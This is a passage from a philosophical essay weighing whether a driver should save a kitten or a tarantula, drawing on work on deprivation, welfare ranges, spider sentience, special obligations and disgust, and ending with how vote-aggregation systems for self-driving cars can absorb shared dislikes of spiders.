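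Another problem, according to Abbate, is that if the value of a life depends on its opportunities for satisfaction, privileged people's lives are worth more than those of oppressed people, who have fewer opportunities. Similarly, a pampered kitten's life would be worth more than a stray's merely because it had been luckier.

### What an animal loses by dying

Regan's explanation of why death is bad resembles the deprivation account, according to which death is bad for an animal to the extent that living longer would have brought it more good. A kitten has nearly its whole life ahead of it, whereas a tarantula as wide as a dinner plate is mostly grown and has already lived a good part of its life.

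The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that this account leaves something out. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he argues that what matters is an individual's "time-relative interest" in continuing to live. This depends on how much good the future holds and on how closely the individual is now connected to its future self, through such things as memory, desires and character. A simple way to write the idea is

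interest in living = *g*₁*c*₁ + *g*₂*c*₂ + *g*₃*c*₃ + …

where *g* is the good in each future year and *c*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the animal's present connection to itself in that year. If every *c* is 1, the formula gives the same result as the deprivation account.

Suppose, for illustration, that every year of life contains one unit of good, and that a kitten's connection to its future self weakens by a fifth each year and a tarantula's by half. A kitten with 14 years left then has an interest in living of about 3.8. A tarantula with 10 years left has an interest of about 1.0, and having 25 years left would barely raise it, because the later years count for so little. Extra years add much less to an animal's interest in living if it has little connection to its future.

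Nobody has measured the psychological connections that McMahan's account relies on in either kittens or tarantulas. His account also makes a kitten's youth less of an advantage. A kitten will change a great deal as it grows up, so it may have a weaker interest in its adult life than a young adult cat has. The same reasoning implies that a newborn baby has a weaker interest in living than an adult does, which many people find hard to accept.

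### Kagan's hierarchy

Singer and many other philosophers believe that the same amount of good counts equally whoever receives it, a view known as unitarianism. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), argues instead that equal interests count for less in animals than in people, and for less in some animals than in others. He suggests, for example, multiplying each individual's well-being by its degree of moral standing.

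Kagan's argument begins with fairness. Many people think that the distribution of well-being matters as well as the total, and that helping someone who is badly off matters more than giving the same benefit to someone who is well off. But even a flourishing animal of a simple kind probably has much less well-being than most people. If its well-being counts as much as a person's, it is among the worst off and has a very strong claim to help. Kagan thinks it absurd that people should have to give up a great deal to raise such animals closer to the human level, so he would rather reject equal standing than the principles of fairness.

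If a tarantula's life contains much less good than a kitten's, the tarantula is worse off. A unitarian who gives priority to the worse off therefore has a reason to favour the tarantula in the driving dilemma. The case for saving the kitten could still be stronger because it has much more to lose, but the priority would reduce the difference. Kagan's hierarchy avoids this odd result by giving the tarantula's low well-being less importance.

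A unitarian could also avoid this conclusion by judging how well off an animal is compared with others of its kind. A healthy tarantula would then not be badly off merely for being a tarantula. Another option is to accept the conclusion and distrust the feeling that it is absurd, since people who benefit from ranking themselves above animals are not impartial judges.

The philosopher Nicolas Delon objects that Kagan counts the same thing twice. An animal's capacity for well-being already affects how large its interests are, so it should not also affect how much those interests count. If a kitten can feel ten times as much as a tarantula, and the same capacity gives it ten times the standing, its pain will count a hundred times as much as the tarantula's. A defender of hierarchy could avoid this by basing standing on something else, such as the ability to make choices, but would have to explain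 why that ability makes pain worse.

Hierarchy also causes problems when applied to humans. If moral standing depends on mental capacities, people with severe cognitive impairments seem to have less of it. Kagan would count capacities that a being could have had, even if it never will have them. Critics reply that these unrealised capacities are too remote from the individual's actual life to matter so much. On balance, the case for hierarchy looks weak. Unitarians can also prefer the kitten if it has more to lose.

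### The evidence that cats and spiders feel

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* reports wide agreement among researchers that at least all healthy adult mammals are conscious. All mammals share brain areas that seem especially important for human emotions, including the anterior cingulate cortex. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that mammals have midbrain circuits for seven basic emotions, such as fear, panic and play. Much of this research used monkeys and rodents, but there is no obvious reason to think cats are an exception, and little reason to doubt that a kitten old enough to wander onto a road can feel pain.

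Spiders are a harder case. Researchers have not found nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damage or the threat of it, in any arachnid. Spiders must still have some way of detecting harm, because they flee from heat and electric shocks and tend their wounds. But an animal can react to damage without feeling anything. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery (2022) warn against relying on signs that also appear in beings that are presumably not conscious, such as plants, single-celled organisms and mammals that have lost most of their brains. Withdrawing from a harmful stimulus is one such sign.

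Elwood (2023), in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, looked for behaviour that goes beyond a reflex. His six criteria are:

- quickly learning to avoid harm
- anxiety
- long-term changes in behaviour
- trading off the avoidance of harm against other needs
- tending or protecting an injured part
- shedding a damaged limb

He found evidence for all six in insects and crustaceans, but only for avoidance learning and limb-shedding in spiders. Jumping spiders, for example, learned to avoid sights they associated with heat or electric shocks.

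Some of the evidence on limb-shedding comes from experiments in which researchers injected components of bee venom into spiders' legs. Four components made spiders shed the leg, and all four cause pain in humans. Five others had no effect, and two of those also cause pain in humans. Elwood sees a pattern in these results, but if the four effective components were picked at random from the nine, all four would be painful to humans about one time in eight. Limb-shedding may also be a reflex, a possibility that Elwood raises about crustaceans.

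Spiders' low score partly reflects a lack of research. Elwood himself describes an experiment whose results may satisfy a third criterion. Male wolf spiders injure females during mating, and the females then become less willing to mate again. Small artificial injuries had the same effect, so the injury itself seems to have changed the females' motivation. *Features Relevant to Invertebrate Sentience, Part 3*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, treats long-term changes in behaviour to avoid harm as better evidence of sentience than simpler forms of learning.

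Few of these experiments involved tarantulas. *Insights Into Spatial Orientation and Cognition in Tarantulas* describes earlier work in which most tarantulas learned to avoid bright light and heat in a T-shaped maze. In a maze with six alleys, most made fewer mistakes and reached the goal faster after ten days of training. The University of Turku's *Tarantulas may use learning and memory to search for food* (2026) reports that wild tarantulas may also remember how to find food and their retreats. These abilities show that tarantulas do not act only on fixed reflexes, but they do not show that tarantulas can suffer.

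In *A test for basic animal consciousness through distraction by inward-directed attention*, Sergi and Rodríguez (2025) make the boldest claim about spiders, that black widows have a basic form of consciousness. They moved black widows between webs the spiders had built, or took them out and put them straight back, and then vibrated a cricket on the web. Of these 66 spiders, 32 wandered for an average of 36 seconds before turning to the cricket. None of 14 undisturbed spiders did. The researchers concluded that the wandering spiders were attending to a remembered web, like a person lost in thought, and they count such attention as basic consciousness.

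Their results leave room for doubt. If spiders search because the web differs from the one they remember, they should have searched more on a web with a different layout. They did not search detectably more, and some began searching even when returned to the web they had just left. A robot checking a stored map could also be slow to notice something, without having any experiences. And even if black widows are aware of their webs, they may not be able to suffer.

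Cross and Jackson write in *Spider Research* that they have no evidence of consciousness in the spiders they study and cannot see how there ever could be any. They add that they still care about the spiders' welfare.

### Acting without knowing

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that people should take precautions once the evidence makes an animal's sentience a realistic possibility, without waiting for proof or for agreement on an exact probability. He thinks the precautions should be proportionate to the risk of suffering, and that the public should help decide what counts as proportionate.

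According to Elwood, a review by Birch's team provided strong enough evidence for the United Kingdom to recognise in law in 2022 that crabs, lobsters and related animals can suffer. *Aquatic and Terrestrial Invertebrate Welfare* lists the review's criteria, which included nociceptors, brain regions that combine different kinds of information, and signs that an injured animal benefits from painkillers. By these standards, the evidence for spiders is much weaker, so it is debatable whether they qualify for precautions. However, steering around a tarantula on an empty road is so easy that even a slight possibility of suffering seems enough to justify it.

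Precaution is less helpful when the car must hit one of the two animals, because it gives the driver a reason to avoid each of them and the driver still has to decide which reason is stronger.

### Welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities' moral weight project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, tried to make welfare comparable across species. Its measure, the welfare range, is the distance between the best and worst experiences a kind of animal can have, relative to humans. If an animal's welfare range is 0.5, its best and worst experiences are half as intense as a human's. The project assumed that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally.

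Nobody can measure the intensity of a pig's pleasure directly, so Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* uses indirect evidence. The researchers searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits that might be connected with the intensity of experience, such as the ability to stop responding to a signal that no longer brings a reward. They used several models to score each species on these traits and divided each score by the human score. They also allowed for the possibility that some animals have more experiences per second than humans. Finally, they multiplied the results by the probability that the species is sentient.

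| Animal | Median estimate (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0–0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0–0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0–0.073 |

The project did not estimate welfare ranges for cats or spiders, but it did estimate the probability that spiders are sentient. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives an average of 0.26 for spiders, with a range from 0.02 to 0.52, compared with 0.93 for pigs and 0.91 for cows. Duffy started from three colleagues' earlier judgements and adjusted them by comparing each animal's abilities with what humans can do unconsciously, which lowered the average for spiders from 0.32 to 0.26. The drop is partly due to gaps in research, because Duffy counted abilities that nobody had studied as missing.

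The estimates have drawn several objections. The number of traits an animal has may be a poor guide to how intensely it feels. The researchers also recorded each trait as present or absent, although many come in degrees. They find it implausible that bees have a wider welfare range than salmon, but kept the result because they had no principled way to correct it. People who think welfare consists of more than pleasure and pain will also want lower figures for animals, though Rethink Priorities argues that this view should reduce them by only about two thirds.

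*Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* raises another objection, arguing that the project's assumptions, applied consistently, would make effects on microorganisms matter more than effects on people. It also reports that Fischer does not think the method works for silkworms or anything simpler. Tarantulas may be complex enough for the method, but they are close enough to its limits that any figure for them is suspect.

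Comparing neuron counts could give a very different answer. Sergi and Rodríguez estimate that most insect and spider brains have between about 5,000 and nearly a million neurons, whereas a cat has hundreds of millions. If welfare ranges were proportional to neuron count, a kitten's would be at least hundreds of times as wide as a tarantula's. Rethink Priorities is sceptical of relying on neuron counts alone, and calls its own estimates placeholders for better ones.

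### A worked example

These pieces fit together in a simple formula:

expected loss = probability of sentience × welfare range × years of life lost

The welfare range here must be the range the animal would have if it were sentient. The estimates in the table above already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying them by that probability would count it twice.

The inputs below are illustrative. Suppose the kitten has a 0.9 probability of being sentient (close to the estimates for pigs and cows), a welfare range of 0.5 and 14 years left to live. Suppose the tarantula has a 0.25 probability of being sentient, a welfare range of 0.05 and 10 years left.

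Kitten: 0.9 × 0.5 × 14 = 6.3

Tarantula: 0.25 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.125

The kitten's expected loss is about 50 times as great. The years of life left are assumptions too, but they matter because females of some tarantula species can live for more than 20 years, longer than most cats. Males usually die much younger, and a fully grown male might have only a year left.

| Assumptions | Kitten's expected loss | Tarantula's expected loss |
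|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 6.3 | 0.125 |
| The tarantula is certainly sentient | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| The tarantula's welfare range is as wide as the kitten's | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| The tarantula is a young female with 25 years left | 6.3 | 0.31 |
| All three changes together | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Stray kitten with two years left; tarantula with a probability of 0.5, a range of 0.1 and 20 years left | 0.9 | 1.0 |

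No single change to the tarantula, or pair of changes, reverses the result. With a longer life alone, it would need to live another 504 years on the starting figures. The last row does reverse the result, and its assumptions aren't extreme. Strays often die young, 0.5 is within Duffy's range for spiders, and the tarantula's welfare range is still only a fifth of the kitten's. If the kitten has less than about three months to live, the tarantula's expected loss is greater even with the other starting figures unchanged.

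The formula also assumes that the two animals' lives are equally good relative to what each is capable of, which may be false. A sick, hungry stray kitten might have more suffering than pleasure ahead of it, in which case a painless death would not be a loss. A spider that sits safely in its burrow for most of the year might be living about as well as a spider can, or might feel nothing in particular for months at a time.

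The comparison between the two animals is more reliable than either figure alone. Taken literally, 6.3 means that a kitten with the best life a kitten can have would lose as much as a person who loses more than six years of healthy life. Many people will think that is far too high. But if the method exaggerates both animals' welfare ranges by the same factor, the kitten still loses about 50 times as much as the tarantula.

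The result for pain is similar. If the collision hurts each animal for the same time and at the same fraction of its capacity for pain, years of life drop out of the formula and the kitten's expected suffering is 36 times the tarantula's. In practice, a wheel would probably kill the tarantula at once, whereas the kitten might lie injured for hours, which strengthens the case for saving the kitten.

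The number of animals also matters to a utilitarian. On the starting figures, 51 tarantulas would together have slightly more to lose than one kitten, so a driver who adds up losses should hit the kitten to save them. Under Regan's worse-off principle, the driver should still save the kitten, even over a million tarantulas.

With one animal in each lane and no further information, the driver therefore has good reason to save the kitten for its own sake. The strength of this presumption depends on guesses about spiders' minds, and the driver should drop it on learning, for instance, that the kitten is about to die anyway. The tarantula's life still has some value. An expected loss of 0.125 is small, but a driver who swerves onto the shoulder to crush a tarantula causes that expected loss without saving anything.

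## Whether ownership, beauty and disgust are moral reasons

A driver who considers only what the two animals can feel and lose has good reason to save the kitten. Many people would add that the kitten probably has an owner, that cats live among people, and that kittens are beautiful and spiders revolting. None of these reasons depends on what happens to the animal. If they are good reasons, they could strengthen the case for the kitten, or reverse it when the kitten is about to die anyway or the spider is one of the last of its species.

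### What owners owe their animals

In *Doing Right by Our Animal Companions*, Burgess-Jackson (1998) complained that philosophers wrote as if a person owes the same duties to every animal. Hardly anyone thinks this way about humans. Parents, for example, have special duties to their own children. Burgess-Jackson argues that people who take an animal into their home, by buying it, adopting it or accepting it as a gift, become responsible for meeting its needs.

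On this account, the duty comes from what the owner did, not from the kind of animal. It therefore protects a tarantula in a terrarium as well as an indoor kitten, since neither can get its own food. According to *Reply to Clare Palmer*, special obligations to domesticated animals fall on whoever currently keeps them, and much the same is true of other animals in human custody.

An owner thus has an extra reason to save their own animal, whether it is a kitten or a tarantula, but it is less clear how strong that reason is. A father may save his own child before a stranger's, but the two children have about the same amount to lose. On the illustrative figures used earlier, a kitten has about 50 times as much to lose as a tarantula, and only a very strong duty of care to the tarantula could outweigh that difference.

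Cooke, in *Duties to Companion Animals*, thinks that bystanders as well as owners have duties to protect pets from harm, which would include a passing driver who adopted neither animal. He thinks these duties arise because a pet is someone's property, depends on someone's care, and is sentient. But a stranger's duty to respect property is a duty to the owner. If the kitten's owner gave a driver permission to crush it, the property objection would disappear, and the kitten would be no better off. LibreTexts' *Pets and Pet Ownership vs. Companion Animals and Animal Guardians* explains that many animal advocates dislike talk of ownership for a similar reason. People may usually destroy what they own, so calling an animal property comes close to denying that its interests count.

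### The owner's grief

An owner's grief gives everyone a reason to spare a pet cat, including a stranger who would never want one. But that reason is the owner's misery, so it applies to any animal an owner loves.

Jaquet argues in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense* that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that feature. If grief is the reason, the driver should favour the animal that somebody would grieve for, and people's general love of kittens is no reason to favour a stray. London has no wild tarantulas, so one on the road has almost certainly escaped from somebody's home, while the kitten may belong to nobody.

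Suppose that when a pet dies, its owner loses a tenth of a year's well-being. In the earlier example, the kitten stood to lose the equivalent of 6.3 years of healthy human life and the tarantula 0.125. Adding the owner's loss of 0.1 nearly doubles the reason to save the tarantula, but it is still far weaker than the reason to save the kitten.

But if those figures are a hundred times too high for both animals, the kitten's loss falls to 0.063, and the 0.1 for the tarantula's owner is enough to favor saving the tarantula. The less weight a driver gives to the animals themselves, the more the choice depends on who would miss them.

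### Pets as members of the community

Some philosophers think that even a stray kitten has a special claim on strangers. Palmer (2011), in *Animal Ethics in Context*, compares a house cat with a Scottish wildcat. The two have much the same capacities, so if only capacities mattered, people would owe them the same. Palmer thinks people owe the house cat more, because humans bred cats to suit themselves and made them dependent, rather as parents create a dependent child. Critics reply that people acquire special obligations only by consenting to them in some way, and a driver who has never kept a pet has not consented.

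Palmer's argument is mainly about helping animals. According to the teaching notes *Palmer, Chap 4*, the duty not to harm an animal rests on its capacities and applies in every setting, while the duty to assist it depends on context. The driver is choosing which animal the car will harm, not which to feed or rescue, so the tarantula's protection depends on its capacities and not on whether it is wild.

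Palmer also thinks that people can have special obligations to those they have helped to harm, and this might give the tarantula an extra claim. In the south-western United States, male tarantulas cross roads every autumn to look for mates. The people who built those roads, and perhaps those who use them, helped to put the spiders in danger.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's *Zoopolis* bases a political theory on membership. As *The animal lovers' paradox* explains, they regard pets as citizens, wild animals as sovereign over their own communities, and animals that live near people but apart from society, such as garden birds, as "denizens". But they do not think a cat's citizenship entitles it to food that requires killing other animals.

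A government may pay for only its own citizens' hospital care, but a driver whose brakes have failed should not steer toward a foreigner to spare a citizen. If nationality is irrelevant to whom a car should hit, it is hard to see why the kitten's honorary citizenship should matter.

*The Mixed Community* (McElwain, 2016) describes the British philosopher Mary Midgley's looser idea of membership. She held that human communities have always included other animals, which people could tame because the animals were social and could form bonds with individual humans. A cat fits this description much better than a tarantula. Midgley also thought duties to swarms of very small or distant animals partly resemble duties to plants, although people still owe such animals something because they are conscious.

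Midgley offers the best support, though modest, for treating the kitten as a kind of neighbour. She accepted that nearness matters morally but denied that it always outweighs other considerations. Some of what makes a cat a good neighbour also matters for other reasons. If companionship makes a cat's life richer, that is already part of what the cat loses by dying. Finding cats easier to understand than spiders would give people better evidence about cats, but it would not make cats more important.

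### Loyalty to one's own kind

In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer restates his argument that speciesism in favour of humans resembles racism and sexism in important ways. "Because he's white" is not a good reason to hire someone, and Singer thinks "because it's human" is no better a reason to give a pain more weight.

The best-known reply is *The Human Prejudice*, by the philosopher Bernard Williams. He agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. But he argues that humans are more important *to us*, and that people who favour humans need not claim anything more.

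A racist might say the same about white people. Williams replies that racists have usually felt the need to say more, for example that black people are less intelligent. Such claims are false, but they suggest that even racists did not think race was a sufficient reason. By contrast, people who hear that there are humans in a burning building start a rescue without needing to know anything else about them.

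Williams compares this attitude to loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group. He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who want to rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some people would resist under the banner "Defend humanity", and Williams thinks this would be an intelligible moral appeal.

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who objects that racists could stop offering reasons for their racism. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they must work. That is a fair reading, but Savulescu's objection still has some force, since a racist who stopped making excuses would be no less wrong. Williams shows that loyalty to humanity is coherent, but that does not make it justified. Grau leaves open when being human should count and how much.

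Resolving this dispute would not help the driver choose between the kitten and the tarantula. *Slandering Speciesism*, which defends partiality to humans, states that speciesism, properly specified, implies nothing about whether people have reason to protect other known animals.

Williams's appeal to loyalty is hard to extend to fellow mammals, because it relied on a loyalty that people already have, and hardly anyone feels solidarity with mammals as such. If loyalty instead weakens the less an animal resembles humans, it is hard to explain why it should not also weaken the less another person resembles oneself. Singer's comparison with racism is strongest here. Jaquet argues in *Speciesism and Tribalism* that people do treat animals better the more those animals resemble humans, and that this comes from the same tendency to favour insiders that produces racism.

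### When the spider is rare

The Gooty sapphire is a metallic blue tarantula from southern India, and conservationists classify it as critically endangered. There are hundreds of millions of domestic cats. If a driver has to hit one or the other, the spider's rarity might be a reason to hit the cat.

That reason would have to be the value of the species. In his early work, the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott treated the whole ecosystem as the highest moral authority. On such a view, saving the tarantula is the obvious choice, especially since cats hunt wildlife. Critics accused Callicott of environmental fascism, meaning he would sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole (Fjellstrom, 2009, *Singer och speciesismen*). He later placed environmental duties alongside duties to family and society, and left traditional human morality almost unchanged.

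Regan took the opposite view, that rights belong to individuals and an animal does not gain a stronger right to live because few others of its kind are left. Midgley points out that protecting animals and protecting the environment often amount to the same thing in practice, because animals need the plants and rivers around them. But the two aims conflict when a car must hit either a common cat or a rare spider.

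A driver can care about both the individuals and the species. On the earlier figures, the kitten loses about 6.2 more than the tarantula, so the driver should save the tarantula for its species' sake only if

increase in the probability of extinction × value of the species > 6.2

If the spider's death makes extinction more likely by one in 10,000, the species would have to be worth more than about 62,000 years of healthy human life. If the spider is the last female able to breed, its death makes extinction almost certain, and the species need only be worth a little more than six years. So rarity matters a great deal in only a few cases. An old male that will never mate again contributes almost nothing to the survival of his species, however rare the species is.

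Some people will object to measuring a species in years of human life, and Regan would reject the whole calculation. But extinction can matter even if species have no value in themselves, because losing a species also deprives other animals of food and people of something to study and admire.

### Whether beauty is a reason

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that no one would ever see, one extremely beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better for the beautiful world to exist. Other philosophers think beauty has value only when somebody enjoys it. On either view, beauty can be a reason to preserve something such as a great painting, though not for the painting's sake, because nothing can be good or bad for a painting.

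Klebl and colleagues found that people give beautiful animals more moral standing than ugly ones. People are wrong to do this. If beauty raised moral standing, a doctor with one dose of a medicine would have a reason to give it to the better-looking of two patients. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the same reasoning should apply to animals.

The remaining reason is beauty, which is also a reason to protect the painting, but it gives little support for favouring a kitten. The world has so many cats that losing one barely reduces the beauty in it. A Gooty sapphire tarantula would be harder to replace, and many people who look at one closely find it beautiful. Williams, who defended partiality to humans, described insects as "truly wonderful". Drivers also can't judge an animal's beauty well from a glance through the windscreen.

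Cuteness is different, because the wish to look after a cute animal is a fact about people. Cuteness would matter morally if, for instance, the sight of a dead kitten upset passers-by, but their distress is a human interest, as the owner's grief is, and usually much smaller than that grief.

### What disgust can reveal

The bioethicist Leon Kass gave the best-known defence of disgust in 1997, when he argued for a ban on human cloning. He wrote that sometimes "the heart has its reasons that reason cannot entirely know". *A Tempered Rationalism for a Tempered Yuck Factor* (Eckl and Deininger, 2024) explains that Kass took widespread revulsion as evidence of wrongdoing, even where nobody can fully explain what is wrong.

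This defence is hard to use against tarantulas, because some people keep them as pets and find them delightful. If Kass sided with those who shudder, he would have to explain why their reaction is the wise one, but he denies that such wisdom always comes with reasons others could assess. Eckl and Deininger also cite a more serious objection, that people who trust their intuitions without asking for reasons may be unable to reject the intuitions of those who condoned slavery.

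The philosopher Jesse Prinz does not need to explain where the wisdom comes from, because on his view feelings make moral judgements true rather than detecting moral facts. But then the collector and the person who loathes spiders can both be right, so neither can correct the other.

In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), Martha Nussbaum rejects disgust as a basis for law. She argues that it rests on irrational ideas of contamination and on people's wish to distance themselves from their own animal bodies. Societies have repeatedly directed disgust at groups they wanted to keep down, including Jews, women and gay men. Nussbaum contrasts it with indignation, which concerns a harm or injustice that other people can examine.

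Eckl and Deininger defend a "tempered" position between Kass and those who dismiss disgust. They follow Midgley, who thought disgust can be an early, inarticulate response to a real problem. Their example is the Belgian Blue, a breed of cattle so heavily muscled that vets deliver more than 90 per cent of the calves by caesarean section. Someone who finds the animal revolting may have sensed that breeding has harmed it before they can say how. But Midgley warned that disgust can also come from unfamiliarity or chance associations, and gave a horror of cats as an example. People therefore have to find out what the feeling is about before they give it any weight.

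Disgust seems to count as a moral reason only when it points to something morally relevant, such as harm, and disgust at the tarantula does not. It might be a warning that the spider could bite or contaminate someone, but the spider can do neither to a driver in a closed car. Even a correct warning would not show that the spider's life matters less. Revulsion at Belgian Blue cattle draws attention to harm the animals suffer, but revulsion at the tarantula only makes people want to get away from it.

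Williams doubted that philosophers can always set disgust aside so easily. He imagined kindly aliens whose faces seethe with what look like worms, and who want to live "rather closely" with humans. Disgust may well be a good reason to refuse to share a home with them, or with a tarantula, but it is not a reason to run either of them over.

### Debunking the low rank of spiders

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by showing what caused it. Jaquet, in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, sets out the general form, which one can apply to spiders as follows:

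1. People believe that a spider's life matters less than a kitten's because spiders frighten and disgust them.
2. Fear and disgust do not track how much an animal's life matters.
3. Therefore, the belief is unjustified.

Jaquet illustrates the idea with Pam, who comes home after a night out and sees a kangaroo sitting at her kitchen table. She remembers eating mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. Pam no longer has a good reason to believe the kangaroo is there, but she hasn't learned that it isn't. Similarly, the debunking argument can remove a reason for thinking that spiders matter less than kittens, but it cannot show that they matter as much.

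The second premise is plausible. Fear and disgust would keep people away from danger and disease whether or not a spider's life mattered. They are not very accurate even about danger, as people's reactions to harmless legless lizards show. Disgust has also led people to many false moral beliefs, as Nussbaum's examples show.

The first premise is only partly true. By the earlier rough estimate, dislike of spiders and scorpions in particular explains about 30 per cent of the difference in how much people want to protect mammals and arachnids. When a belief has several causes, Jaquet proposes subtracting the confidence that the faulty ones contributed. If a driver is 95 per cent sure that the kitten matters more, and 20 percentage points of that came from disgust, the driver should be only 75 per cent sure.

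But subtraction gives the wrong answer when the causes overlap. The scientific evidence about pain might have made the same driver 90 per cent sure without any disgust. A better question is how confident the driver would be on the good evidence alone. A driver who has considered what cats and spiders can feel may have little to revise, but one who has only ever felt disgust at spiders has no justification left.

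Convenience may be another faulty cause of beliefs about how much animals matter. Jaquet argues that people who eat meat come to believe that animals matter little because the belief makes them feel better about eating them, and people who kill spiders in the house may come to believe that spiders matter little for the same reason.

One reply is that affection for kittens is just as suspect as disgust. Large eyes and round faces probably move people because their ancestors had to look after human babies. A cuddly toy with the same features has a similar effect, though it feels nothing. The philosopher Guy Kahane, whom Jaquet quotes, warns that anyone who debunks an opponent's belief should first check that their own doesn't have a similar cause. A critic who tells people to feel for spiders what they feel for kittens is relying on a feeling no more trustworthy than disgust.

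The reply is correct about affection, but it does not justify ranking spiders low. Disgust at the spider and affection for the kitten both favour the kitten, so they do not cancel out. A driver who stops trusting either feeling has less reason to save the kitten. The kitten's remaining advantage comes from evidence about what mammals can feel, and that evidence applies equally to rats.

Unlike disgust, affection can lead people to good evidence about an animal. People who are fond of a cat notice when it limps or hides, and a vet can then check whether it is ill or hurt. People who find spiders disgusting keep away from them and so learn little about them. But affection can also lead people to imagine feelings that the cat does not have.

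One could extend the reply and argue that the belief that suffering matters is also a product of evolution. Jaquet answers that the case against moral beliefs in general is much weaker than the case against this kind of bias. People may reach some moral truths through general intelligence, just as eyes that evolved to see things on Earth can also see the stars. If that answer fails, the kitten's claim to protection is as doubtful as the spider's, so the argument still gives no reason to rank one above the other.

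### Which reasons survive

| Reason | For whom it is a reason | Which animal it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Grief | Everyone | The one somebody loves |
| Rarity | Everyone, unless only individuals matter | The one whose death makes extinction more likely |
| Beauty | Everyone, but weakly | The one whose beauty is harder to replace |
| Duty of care | The owner | The owner's own animal |
| Membership of human society | Perhaps everyone, as a tie-breaker | The kitten |
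| Loyalty to humanity | Nobody, when both victims are animals | Neither |
| Fear or disgust | Nobody, when the spider threatens no one | Neither |

Membership of human society is the only reason in the table that favours the kitten because it is a cat, and it is one of the weakest. Grief, the duty of care, rarity and beauty can all favour the tarantula, depending on the facts. When a stranger has to choose between a stray kitten and a common wild tarantula, none of these reasons adds much to the case based on what the animals can feel and lose.

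## How learning systems pick up rankings of animals

A machine that learns from people can pick up a ranking of animals even if nobody writes one down. That ranking may rest partly on fear and disgust, which are poor reasons for ranking a spider below other animals. Engineers may fit a model to people's votes about which victim a car should hit, and those votes reflect the voters' dislikes. They may also train a system on ordinary text, where people write about cats and snakes in very different ways. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn first from text and then usually from people's ratings of their answers, so attitudes to animals can enter at either stage.

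### Turning votes into a rule

Preference aggregation means combining many people's choices into one rule for a machine. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed a way to do this for self-driving cars and built a working version from 18.3 million Moral Machine decisions by 1.3 million people. They meant it only for emergencies in which the car cannot avoid a collision and the law does not settle what it should do. It has four steps:

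1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes.
2. An algorithm estimates from the answers how much weight that voter gives to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of dogs or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
3. The algorithm averages the weights of all the voters.
4. In an emergency, the car scores each possible outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score.

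For the second step, the researchers assume that a voter's utility for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features plus some random noise. If *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the weighted sums for two outcomes, then

P(voter chooses A over B) = Φ(*u*(A) − *u*(B))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives about 84 per cent. This is almost the same idea as the value-of-life scale that researchers fitted to drivers in a simulator, with a slightly different curve.

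Averaging the voters' models in advance saves time, because a car with failed brakes cannot run 1.3 million separate models. It also makes the choice of voting rule matter less. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, once the models are averaged this way, the outcome with the highest score is a winner under nearly all common voting rules. When they tested the average model on choices between two outcomes, it picked the same winner as a vote based on the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time. This test measures how well the average represents the voters, not whether the voters are right.

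The researchers accept that some visitors to the website were badly informed or answered carelessly, but they expect much of this noise to cancel out. Mistakes cancel out only when voters make them in different directions, so a dislike that most voters share will still affect the result.

### How a shared dislike becomes the rule

Suppose three voters, Ana, Ben and Carla, rank a tarantula and a land crab. All three believe the two animals have the same amount to lose, and this belief contributes 1.0 to each animal's value. A crab once pinched Ana, so she subtracts 0.6 from the crab's value. Ben keeps crabs and adds 0.6. Carla has no feelings about crabs. All three dislike spiders, so they subtract 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively from the tarantula's value.

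| Voter | Value of the crab | Value of the tarantula |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Ben | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Carla | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Ana's and Ben's feelings about crabs cancel out, so the crab's average value equals what all three think it has to lose. The dislike of spiders remains in the average, so the tarantula ends up 0.7 behind.

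According to the formula, someone with these average values would save the crab about 76 per cent of the time. But the car always picks the higher score, so it will save the crab every time. It will even run over three tarantulas (3 × 0.3 = 0.9) to save one crab, although all three voters believe each spider has as much to lose as the crab.

The algorithm receives only the voters' choices, not the subtractions in the table. It would assign the tarantula the same 0.3 if the voters had no feelings about spiders and made the same choices because of what they had read about spiders' nervous systems. An engineer who wanted to remove only the effect of disgust would therefore not know how much to adjust the score.

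With a kitten in place of the crab, the dislike would probably make no difference, because the kitten would be preferred anyway. The dislike matters when the other considerations are evenly balanced or favour the spider.

Averaging can also give a different result from a majority vote. If two voters each favour the tarantula by 0.2 and a third favours the crab by 1.0, the crab wins by an average of 0.2, although most of the voters would save the tarantula. In this model, a large difference mostly shows that a voter is consistent. Someone with a phobia who chooses against the spider every time therefore has more influence than someone who thinks about each case and wavers.

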